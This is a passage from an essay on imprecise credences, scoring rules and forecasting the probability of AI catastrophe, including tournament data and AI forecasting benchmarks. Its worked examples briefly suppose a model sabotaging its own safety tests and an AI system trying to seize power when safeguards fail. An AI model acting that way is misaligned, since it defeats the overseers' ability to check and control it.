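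Someone whose range is 10% to 80% may refuse both bets, because bet A has an expected value of −$5 at 80% and bet B has an expected value of −$7.50 at 10%. Suppose she follows maximality, the rule that one option must be chosen over another only if it has higher expected value under every probability in the range. She is then permitted to refuse either bet when it is considered alone. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have given her $5 for certain.

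The same problem arises with numbers other than 40% and 60%. The woman who will buy the catastrophe ticket for at most 5 cents and sell it for at least 20 can't be locked into a loss. But suppose someone offers to buy a ticket from her for 15 cents and then to sell her one for 10. She refuses both offers, although accepting both would have earned her 5 cents with no risk.

Elga argues that a rational person has an exact credence, not that the evidence singles out one number. On his view, two people with the same evidence could have credences of 5% and 20%. He admits he has no further argument for his main premise, that a rational person would not refuse both bets. He can only invite readers to imagine someone refusing both and to agree that something has gone wrong.

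The simplest solution is to bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, and accept both bets. But this makes a ticket that pays $100 on toothpaste worth exactly $45, and anyone who thought the evidence too poor for an exact credence should be equally suspicious of an exact price.

The midpoint rule is worse than that. Suppose you know nothing about two claims, X and Y, so your range for every combination of them is 0% to 100%. You then price three $1 tickets at 50 cents each: one on "X and Y", one on "X but not Y", and one on X alone. A bookmaker sells you the first two for a dollar and buys the third from you for 50 cents. The payouts cancel whether or not X and Y are true, so you lose 50 cents.

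### Replies, and what they cost

In one group of replies, the first choice constrains the second. In the boldest version, refusing bet A narrows your range to 60% to 80%, so you must then accept bet B. Elga objects that you would be changing your mind without any evidence. By the same reasoning, if your range for rain permits wearing either a poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would have to make you confident that it will rain.

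You could instead keep your range and plan to accept B if you refuse A. Or you could judge the sequence as a whole, so that each refusal is permissible but refusing both is not. Elga replies to both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has just refused bet A and is now offered bet B. In the other she was never offered A. Bet B has the same possible payoffs in both situations and her beliefs are the same, so Elga argues that she can't be free to refuse it in one but not the other. Elga considers a rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a superstition.

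Defenders of "resolute choice", such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, accept such a rule because people who keep to their plans sometimes do better. Sally's plan would certainly have earned her more than refusing both bets. The drawback is that her past choices can bind her even when they make no difference to anything she cares about.

In a different reply, the bettor follows the worst-case rule and looks ahead. If she has accepted A, accepting B guarantees her $5, while refusing B leaves her with A alone, which is worth −$5 at the top of her range. So she would accept B. If she has refused A, B is worth −$7.50 at the bottom of her range, so she would refuse it too and end up with nothing. She can foresee both outcomes, so she accepts A and then B.

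Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga concedes that the rule escapes his argument, which he had originally denied. The concession is substantial because his case depended on there being no acceptable way to make choices with a range. People still use the original argument. In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorsed the conclusion, linked to the errata, and used that conclusion to dismiss an argument that altruists can't justify preferring any action to any other.

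But the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga notes. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the rule prevents the double refusal when bettors look ahead, if they are certain that they will choose rationally, remember their first choice and not change their minds about H. He also proves that maximality permits the double refusal even then. Either answer to bet B may be permissible under maximality, so a bettor deciding about A can't count on accepting B later.

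The remaining option is to say that refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. Isaac Levi had already accepted in the 1980s that his own theory allows a rational person to refuse both bets. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2. He wrote that he was sure "cowards may be rational", though he wasn't sure whether such people were cowards.

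Chandler adds that the bettor never chooses directly between accepting both bets and refusing both. If she did, even maximality would require her to accept both, because gaining $5 is better whatever the probability of H. The obvious weakness of this reply is that, even though she knows all the offers in advance, the theory permits her to end up with an outcome she can see is worse in every case. But it doesn't force her to, so a person with a range can notice the free $5 and take it.

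Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, tries to keep both the range and Elga's verdict by treating an imprecise credence as vague, in the way that "bald" is vague. On one common account of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every way of making the vague term exact. Every exact credence in H requires accepting at least one of the bets, so refusing both is definitely irrational. But if someone offers you only bet A, there may be no fact about whether you should accept it, which gives you little guidance when you have to decide.

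Elga shows that a range combined with a permissive rule can allow wasteful choices, and each way of fixing this has drawbacks. But he does not show that the evidence supports a single number. In the encyclopedia's entry on imprecise probabilities, Bradley notes that a similar argument would prove that no two goods are ever incomparable. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine may also waste opportunities by wavering, but few people would conclude that the values of the two careers must be exactly comparable.

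### Bets that nobody can collect

A Dutch book produces a loss only if someone places and settles the bets, and nobody can settle a bet on human extinction if it happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1 in 2100 if humanity is extinct by then, and the buyer also pays for it in 2100. The ticket is worthless to her whether she thinks extinction has a 1% or a 50% chance. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth the full dollar to her, because it pays in every future in which she could use the money.

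Someone who values a bet that pays $1 on extinction at $0, and one that pays $1 on survival at $1, obeys the rules of probability, so no bookmaker could exploit her. But her prices would wrongly suggest that she was certain of survival. Hájek lists several circumstances in which prices and credences differ. Two of them apply to extinction: nobody could verify the claim, and the event is connected with what the bet is worth.

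Paying a bet on extinction in advance helps a little. A sceptic could give a worried person $100 today, in return for $200 in fourteen years if humanity still exists. If you ignore interest, the deal is good for the worried person only if the chance of extinction is above 50%. But at 5% interest, $200 in fourteen years is worth about $101 today, so anyone who can borrow and save at that rate gains from the deal if the chance is above about 1%. The terms people accept therefore depend on interest rates as well as on how likely they think extinction is. This calculation also leaves out the risk that the worried person won't repay.

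Savage's method has a related difficulty. To separate how likely an event is from how much you care about the prize, he needed prizes that are equally valuable whatever happens. After extinction, nobody is left to receive a prize. If you refuse to pay for the extinction ticket, you may think extinction is impossible or the prize is useless, and your choices alone won't show which. Ramsey's point about consistency still holds, since it is a mistake to value a guaranteed dollar at $1.05. Smaller catastrophes are easier to bet on. If AI killed 10% of humanity, most winners could still collect, although the money might buy much less.

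Elga's problem arises even without a payout. Suppose a government's range for extinction is 5% to 20%, and extinction has a value of −100. In January it can buy a measure that would certainly prevent extinction for 8. If it declines, it can buy the same protection in February for 12. Nothing can go wrong in the meantime, and the government knows about both offers.

Under maximality, the government may decline in January and plan to do without the measure, because at 5% the measure costs more than the expected loss. In February, with no new evidence, it may buy the measure after all, because at 20% the expected loss is greater than 12. It would then pay 12 for something it could have had for 8. Under the worst-case rule, or with a single credence above 8%, it would buy in January. With a single credence below 8%, it would decline both times. A government with a credence of 1% and one with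 a credence of 90% both avoid the waste, so avoiding it doesn't help in choosing between the two numbers.

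## Accuracy and the forecasting record

A forecaster who always gives a 1% chance of rain and one who always gives 90% can both have consistent beliefs, but after a few weeks you can tell which is more accurate. Defenders of single numbers have therefore turned from consistency to accuracy. Some philosophers argue that a person who cares only about accuracy never has a reason to hold a range of probabilities. Forecasting researchers have tested whether people who give more precise probabilities are more accurate.

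### Grading a single number

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2018. If he had lost power by then, the score would have been (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. He stayed in power, so the score was 0.6² = 0.36.

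Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If your credence in an AI catastrophe by some date is 10% and you report 10%, you expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting 0% or 20% would worsen that to 0.10. In general, someone with credence p who reports r expects a score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report their true credence, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse.

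If the penalty were the unsquared gap between your forecast and the outcome, your best report would be 0%, because you think the event probably won't happen. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability you gave to whatever happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score but penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily. The penalty is infinite if you give 0% to something that then happens.

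In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used inaccuracy to argue that credences must obey the rules of probability. His argument applies to the woman whose betting prices implied a credence of 25% that a catastrophe will happen and 80% that it won't. Her Brier scores for the two claims add up to 1.2025 if there is a catastrophe and 0.1025 if there isn't. If she had lowered each credence by 2.5 points, so that they added up to 100%, the totals would have been 1.20125 and 0.10125. Lower Brier scores are better, so she could have worked out in advance that the second pair of credences would be more accurate whatever happened.

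Joyce proved that, for any measure of inaccuracy that meets his conditions, every set of credences that breaks the rules has such a rival (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*). Later theorems cover strictly proper scores more generally, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) looks for the weakest assumption that still gives the result. The choice of score matters because, with the unsquared gap, no pair of credences adding up to 100% beats hers in both cases.

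Unlike a Dutch book argument, this argument doesn't involve bets, so it applies even to human extinction, after which nobody could collect. But Joyce's theorem compares single probabilities only with each other. It doesn't show whether to believe 1% or 90%, or whether someone with a range should give it up, because comparing a range with a single number requires a way to score ranges too.

### Grading a range

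Suppose a forecaster reports 5% to 20%. You could score the range by averaging the Brier scores of its two ends, which gives about 0.771 if the catastrophe happens and 0.021 if it doesn't. But a single estimate of 14% would score 0.740 or 0.020, which is lower, and therefore better, in both cases, so she has no reason to report the range under this rule.

You could be more generous and score whichever end is closer to the outcome, which gives 0.64 or 0.0025. Now a forecaster whose credence is exactly 10%, and who would score 0.81 or 0.01 by saying so, does better by pretending to have a range. (She would do better still by reporting 0% to 100%, which always scores zero.)

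No compromise between these two methods works, however you score the range. If some single number scores at least as well as the range whether or not the event happens, a forecaster who believes the range loses nothing by reporting that number instead. If there is no such number, then some single number scores worse than the range in both cases, and forecasters who believe that number have a reason to report the range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved more generally that no scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper if every score is a single real number. For forecasters who follow the worst-case rule, they offer a score with several components, in which the later ones only break ties.

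This was awkward for Joyce, who had come to think that sets of probabilities represent belief better than single numbers do. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that this position is incompatible with his view that accuracy is what makes credences rational. Miriam Schoenfield reached a similar conclusion but left open which of the two views to give up. If thin evidence does call for a range, rationality requires more than accuracy. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who think beliefs also need justification, would presumably welcome that conclusion.

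Jason Konek has tried to defend ranges by changing what counts as an error. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a catastrophe happens. Someone who reports a range of 5% to 20% declines to say whether selling the ticket for 10 cents is a good deal. If no catastrophe happens, she has failed to endorse a good deal, and if one does, she has avoided endorsing a terrible one. Konek's scores average the errors of endorsing bad bets and failing to endorse good ones. He hopes to show that for every coherent range there is a score under which no rival is sure to do better. That would make ranges defensible, but the score has to be chosen to suit the range, and a forecasting tournament needs the same score for everyone.

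Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) argue in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that a forecaster with a range can't decide what to report because she doesn't know how the user of the forecast will turn the range into a decision. If the user announces a fixed method, such as taking the midpoint, she might as well report the midpoint itself. They therefore propose that the user choose the method at random and tell the forecaster only the probability of each method.

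In a simplified version, a coin toss decides whether the low or the high end of her reported range is scored with the Brier score. She agrees to judge each case by the same end of her own range, so her best report is her true range, 5% to 20%. The impossibility theorems still hold when the two can't communicate, and the forecaster has to accept someone else's way of resolving her indecision. The method also needs an outcome to score.

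### How much accuracy rounding loses

Forecasting tournaments have mostly scored single probabilities, and their results help show how precise those probabilities can usefully be. Friedman and colleagues studied this using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The data included 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

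The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broader category and calculated how much worse its Brier score became. They did this with three sets of categories. The set of seven corresponds to the standard phrases of US intelligence reports, such as "very unlikely". The set of three corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and the set of two to phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

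The table gives the median loss across questions, using equal categories. "Superforecasters" are people who finished in the top 2% in a tournament year. The figures by time horizon come from an earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), which covered 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. They leave out the easiest forecasts, those of 5% or less made in a question's last two weeks.

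| Forecasts | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Individuals without training | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone, up to 29 days ahead | 2.6% | 11.7% | 42.0% |
| Everyone, 83 days or more ahead | 0.7% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Superforecasters, up to 29 days ahead | 40.7% | 312.3% | 757.1% |
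| Superforecasters, 83 days or more ahead | 5.6% | 21.0% | 62.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters are enormous partly because their median score was only 0.032, so a small absolute change is a large relative one. Still, rounding good forecasters' numbers loses information, and an hour of training and some teamwork are enough to make fine distinctions more useful. Education and mathematical ability made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

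It is unclear whether this carries over to AI catastrophe. The average forecast looked only 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't settle the matter for forecasts over several years. They stress that rounding still hurt accuracy at longer horizons, but the losses were much smaller. When superforecasters' estimates were rounded to seven categories, the loss was 40.7% for forecasts less than a month ahead and 5.6% for those about three months or more ahead. This trend can't be extrapolated to 2100, but it gives no reason to expect the difference between 10% and 12% to mean much over decades.

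Most estimates of AI catastrophe are also near the bottom of the scale, where the value of precision depends heavily on who is forecasting. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The published data show this for superforecasters. When they gave a probability of 14% or less, rounding it to one of seven categories worsened their median score by 32%. For forecasters in general, the same rounding improved the median score by 0.5%. An AI researcher with no forecasting record who says "3%" instead of "somewhere under 14%" may not be adding any accuracy.

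More basically, the study doesn't test sets of probabilities. It represents each category by its midpoint, which is a single number, so it compares fine point estimates with coarse ones. Someone who reports "5% to 20%" because her evidence doesn't favour any number in that range isn't rounding, and she has told her audience more than "unlikely" would. The study is a good argument against replacing numbers with vague words, but most defenders of ranges don't want to do that.

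### Can anyone demonstrate skill at this?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against using such forecasts at all. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past events. Insurers can predict car accidents because there are many comparable drivers, and changing the comparison group might move the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. We can't learn much from any of these about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

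A forecaster can instead deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI catastrophe depends on technology and politics, for which no such theory exists.

That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

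Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if a forecaster who can't explain her reasons has been right about other things, such as elections, that doesn't show she can forecast AI catastrophe. They add that overestimating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

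Those numbers assume, oddly, that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the 1% of events whose probability is below the lowest the cautious forecaster will give, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. About a thousand of those questions concern rare events, so a test made up only of rare events would need about a thousand questions, which is a lot but feasible for a large tournament. The scoring rules are therefore less of an obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

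The main obstacle to judging the accuracy of these forecasts is a shortage of comparable events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 similar, independent potential disasters a 1% chance of happening, and another gives each a 5% chance. The first expects one disaster and the second expects five. But even if the true rate is 5%, there is a 12% chance of two or fewer disasters, which would give the 1% forecaster the better logarithmic score.

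If one forecaster gives each of 200 comparable events a 1% chance of disaster and another gives each a 5% chance, the second gets the better logarithmic score when at least five disasters happen. The chance of that is about 5% if the true rate is 1%, and the chance of four or fewer is about 3% if the true rate is 5%. So it takes around 200 events to tell the two forecasters apart with about 95% reliability, or roughly 300 with the Brier score.

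Human extinction can happen only once, so a forecaster can't build a track record on it. If one forecaster puts the risk by a certain date at 1% and another puts it at 5%, they give survival probabilities of 99% and 95%. Survival to that date would therefore shift the odds between them by about 4% in favor of the first. Smaller AI disasters would provide more data, but only if they are similar enough to extinction to count as evidence about it, so the problem of finding comparable events remains.

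Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages inflated estimates. They write that because scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events so heavily, a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that she should report the mean. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that the right figure is 0.1% and 10% likely that it is 10%. The mean is about 1.1%, eleven times the median. Reporting it doesn't inflate her estimate, because 1.1% is her credence. Someone who holds a set of probabilities without weighting them has no mean to report, and she can't use an ordinary scoring rule to decide what to report.

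### A reply from Metaculus

An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus answered that probabilities are useful even when nobody can check them, because they can show why two people disagree. Suppose you put existential risk from AI at one in a million and I put it at 10%. You also give a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day, and I give it 80%. If the attack happened, you might raise your estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand while I raised mine only to 10.2%, because I already expected the attack.

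The numbers in this example are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe after it is already one in 100,000, ten times your original estimate. In a way the error supports the reply, because nobody could have caught it if you had said only "extremely unlikely".

The reply also points to the value of watching a forecast change. In mid-December 2021, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the Metaculus community put the chance at 34%. The forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but it concerns an event a few weeks away, with troops visibly gathering at the border. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of that kind.

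The reply is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probabilities. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They argue, roughly, that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, but that is a principle about government and doesn't make their own estimate more reliable.

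### Forecasts of AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because those are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build up a record. Their recent record is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

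The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize) in about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of this happening that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years.

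Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The forecasts were on the questions closest to AI catastrophe that anyone has been able to score. The results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that, if we must trust anyone's estimate of extinction risk, it should be the superforecasters', who usually beat specialists.

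However, these misses are not independent. Todd says many of his came from doubting that a faster trend, which began in 2024, would continue. Someone who made that mistake would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so a dozen failed forecasts may reflect little more than one error.

Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress were wrong about capability, which is only part of the risk. In Carlsmith's chain, raising the probability that powerful AI arrives from 65% to 100% raises the final probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.9%. These forecasters have good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but most of the disagreement about catastrophe is over what happens after it arrives.

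### AI forecasters

AI systems can now produce forecasts far more cheaply than a team of people. The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model tested. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* presented a specialised system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

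According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems on the institute's leaderboard had reached that level by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often call for judgment about one-off events.

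Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their accuracy. The company also suspects that some systems copy the market. An earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown.

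The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the first objection is fair, and the institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. But a contest with new human forecasts produced a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

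None of these contests shows how well AI forecasts over decades, and p(doom) also depends on conditional questions, such as Carlsmith's question of whether some such systems will seek power if people build them. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The institute's experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that AI is probably still behind the best human forecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade, because there is no outcome to compare them with if the condition is never met.

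Governments mostly want to know what a policy would cause, which is even harder to forecast. The institute's researchers are studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare an AI's forecast with the full spread of results from each choice. This may show how much less accurate the AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones, though it can't establish how well the AI would forecast the effects of a real law.

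## Sets of probabilities and how they respond to evidence

The standard way to revise a single probability is to apply Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Forecasters who use a range also need a rule for revising it. Isaac Levi, James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley helped develop a theory that provides one by treating the range as a summary of a set of probability assignments.

Each member of the set assigns an exact probability to every claim and follows the ordinary rules of probability. The lower probability of AI catastrophe is the smallest value any member assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the lower probability of catastrophe is 5%, the upper probability of no catastrophe is 95%, because the member that assigns 5% to catastrophe assigns 95% to no catastrophe.

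A set of probability functions contains information that its range leaves out. Suppose your range is 2% to 15% for a catastrophe by 2040 and 5% to 20% for one by 2050. Because the ranges overlap, they don't by themselves show which claim you think is more likely. But no member of the set can give the 2050 claim a lower probability, since anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050. On the usual reading, you are more confident of one claim than another only if every member gives it a higher probability.

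### Why thin evidence might call for a set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who denied in 1921 that people could put a number on every probability. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates the modern argument with three urns, each containing a hundred marbles. In the first, half the marbles are black and half are white. The second has black and white marbles in unknown proportions, and the third has marbles of unknown colours. The problem is to say how likely a random marble from each urn is to be black.

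The answer for the half-and-half urn is 50%. If you treat possibilities as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any of them, the answer for the black-and-white urn is also 50%. For the last urn, the same reasoning gives 50% if you divide the possibilities into "black" and "not black", but 1 in 11 if you use the eleven basic colour words of English. You have no evidence for choosing one division over the other.

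Joyce thinks an exact number goes wrong even when it is obvious how to divide up the possibilities, because it commits you to opinions about other things. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, quotes his example of a coin with an unknown bias. If you treat every bias as equally likely, then every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, or 16.8%, which is slightly more than the 16.7% chance of rolling a one with a fair die. You would therefore have to prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one. Joyce asks whether you know enough to call the bet on the die a mistake. Carr answers that you don't, but that you can have an exact credence and still be unsure whether your evidence justifies it.

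Evidence can also be plentiful and conflicting. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, describes a detective who knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 blame Smith, whose gun killed the victim. But Smith has an alibi, and Jones left footprints at the scene. The detective has no idea who did it. He then learns that 69 witnesses blamed Smith, not 68. If his credence in Smith's guilt had been exactly 50%, he would now have to think Smith the more likely culprit, which seems wrong. If he instead has a set of credences from 30% to 70%, each can rise a little without all of them passing 50%.

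Schoenfield nevertheless believes that evidence always supports an exact credence, and that people may have vaguer ones because their ability to weigh evidence is limited. Joyce and Kaplan think that evidence sometimes supports no exact credence.

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that most people already accept some imprecision. In Clifton's example, a friend says the probability of rain tomorrow is "0.50496847". The answer is silly, but she could defend it with the usual arguments for exact credences: that people who give more decimals are more accurate, that dropping digits throws away information, or that a bookmaker could exploit her if she had no exact number. Clifton concludes that if these arguments fail for the eighth decimal, they don't rule out imprecision in principle, and the only question left is how much imprecision each case calls for.

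One reader replied that exact credences describe an ideal reasoner, whom people can only approximate. This reply works only if an ideal reasoner would have grounds for the eighth digit, and Kaplan denies that. Another reader pointed out that 0.5 is just as exact as 0.50496847, since both are single numbers. The longer one sounds silly because stating it suggests that the extra digits matter and that new evidence would hardly change the friend's mind. The extra digits change the value of a $100 ticket by only about 50 cents.

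The point about digits explains why the friend sounds silly without giving up exact credences. Someone who concedes only the eighth digit has accepted a range one ten-millionth wide, which is far narrower than a range from 5% to 20%.

### Computing a range

Sometimes exact probabilities for two events give only a range for the probability that both happen. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that an AI system will try to seize power and a 30% chance that the safeguards against this will fail, but you don't know how the two are related. If they are independent, the probability of both is 12%. If the system always makes the attempt when safeguards fail, it is 30%, and if it makes the attempt only when safeguards work, it is zero. In general, if two events have probabilities a and b, the probability of both lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.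 Choosing 12% assumes independence, which you don't know to be true.

In 1996 Walley published a method for computing a range of probabilities from observations when you start with no information. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) presents the method's standard example. You draw six marbles from a bag of unknown contents: blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. You then want to know how likely the next one is to be red.

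Laplace's rule adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. If the outcomes are "red" and "not red", it gives 2/8, or 25%. If they are red, blue and green, it gives 2/9, or 22%, and with eleven colours it gives 2/17, or 12%. Walley wanted an answer that doesn't depend on how you divide up the outcomes. His model adds s imaginary observations, but leaves open what they were. After k red marbles in n draws, each member of the set gives

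probability of red = (k + st)/(n + s)

where t is the probability that this member gave to red before any draws, and can be anything between 0 and 1. The range therefore runs from k/(n + s), as if none of the imaginary marbles was red, to (k + s)/(n + s), as if they all were. With s = 2, it is 12.5% to 37.5%, however you sort the other colours.

You can apply the formula to AI catastrophe by treating each year as a draw. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe next year, given that there has been none so far. The three starting points for counting years are the release of ChatGPT, an arbitrary date ten years ago, and the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field.

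| Years without a catastrophe | Laplace's rule | Walley, s = 1 | Walley, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.7% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 33.3% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0 to 9.1% | 0 to 16.7% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 0 to 1.4% | 0 to 2.8% |

Laplace's figure is always the midpoint of Walley's range when s = 2. The width of the range is s/(n + s), so with a larger s you need more observations to narrow it to a given width. You can't determine from the data which s to use.

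The choice of years matters even more. Splitting the ten years into days only raises the upper value for the next year from 16.7% to 17.4%, but moving the starting point from 1956 to the release of ChatGPT makes the upper value twelve times higher. The formula also assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of catastrophe. Hardly anyone believes that about AI, because today's systems can do far more than those of 2016, let alone 1956. So the range "0 to 16.7%" depends on a strong assumption, and it ignores everything people know about AI except that it hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. For human extinction, the lower end can never rise above zero, because no one would survive to record the event.

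### Updating each member

When new evidence arrives, you apply Bayes' rule to each probability in the set. Suppose your range for AI catastrophe is 5% to 20%, and researchers catch a model sabotaging its own safety tests. You judge this four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, rises to odds of 4 to 19, which is about 17%. A probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, rises to even odds, or 50%.

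The new range, 17% to 50%, is wider than the old one. But two more independent discoveries of the same strength would narrow it to between 77% and 94%, and further ones would narrow it more. The range narrows because the evidence points to catastrophe equally strongly under every member of the set, and because no member started too close to zero.

### Sets that never narrow

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, shows what can happen without a limit on the starting probabilities. In the example, either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are. You have no idea which, so you express your uncertainty with a set of probabilities from 0 to 1. You then draw marbles, putting each one back.

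Every green marble multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten, so a member that started at 1% will reach 99.9% after five green marbles in a row. But however many green marbles you draw, some members started so low that they are still at 1%. Your range is therefore still 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles in a row, even if you exclude the members at exactly 0 and 1.

Joyce accepts this consequence for his coin of unknown bias: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". He reasons that learning requires some prior view of how the data bear on the question, which you lack here. This is reasonable for the coin, but it doesn't fit Rinard's urn, where you know exactly how strongly each green marble favours "all green".

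Rinard concludes that a set running from 0 to 1 is never the right response to ignorance. She also argues, more simply, that you should be more confident of drawing a green marble from an urn you know is all green than from one you know nothing about. The set of probabilities for drawing green from the unknown urn therefore can't include 100%.

Vallinder proves that a narrower starting range does not guarantee learning. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is unknown, and your range for the first toss is 5% to 20%. If your set includes every distribution over the coin's bias with an average in that range, some members will change extremely slowly. One might start at 19% and give that estimate the weight of a million past tosses. After a thousand tails in a row, it will still give heads a probability of 18.98%. However many tosses you see, your range will include everything between 5% and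 20%.

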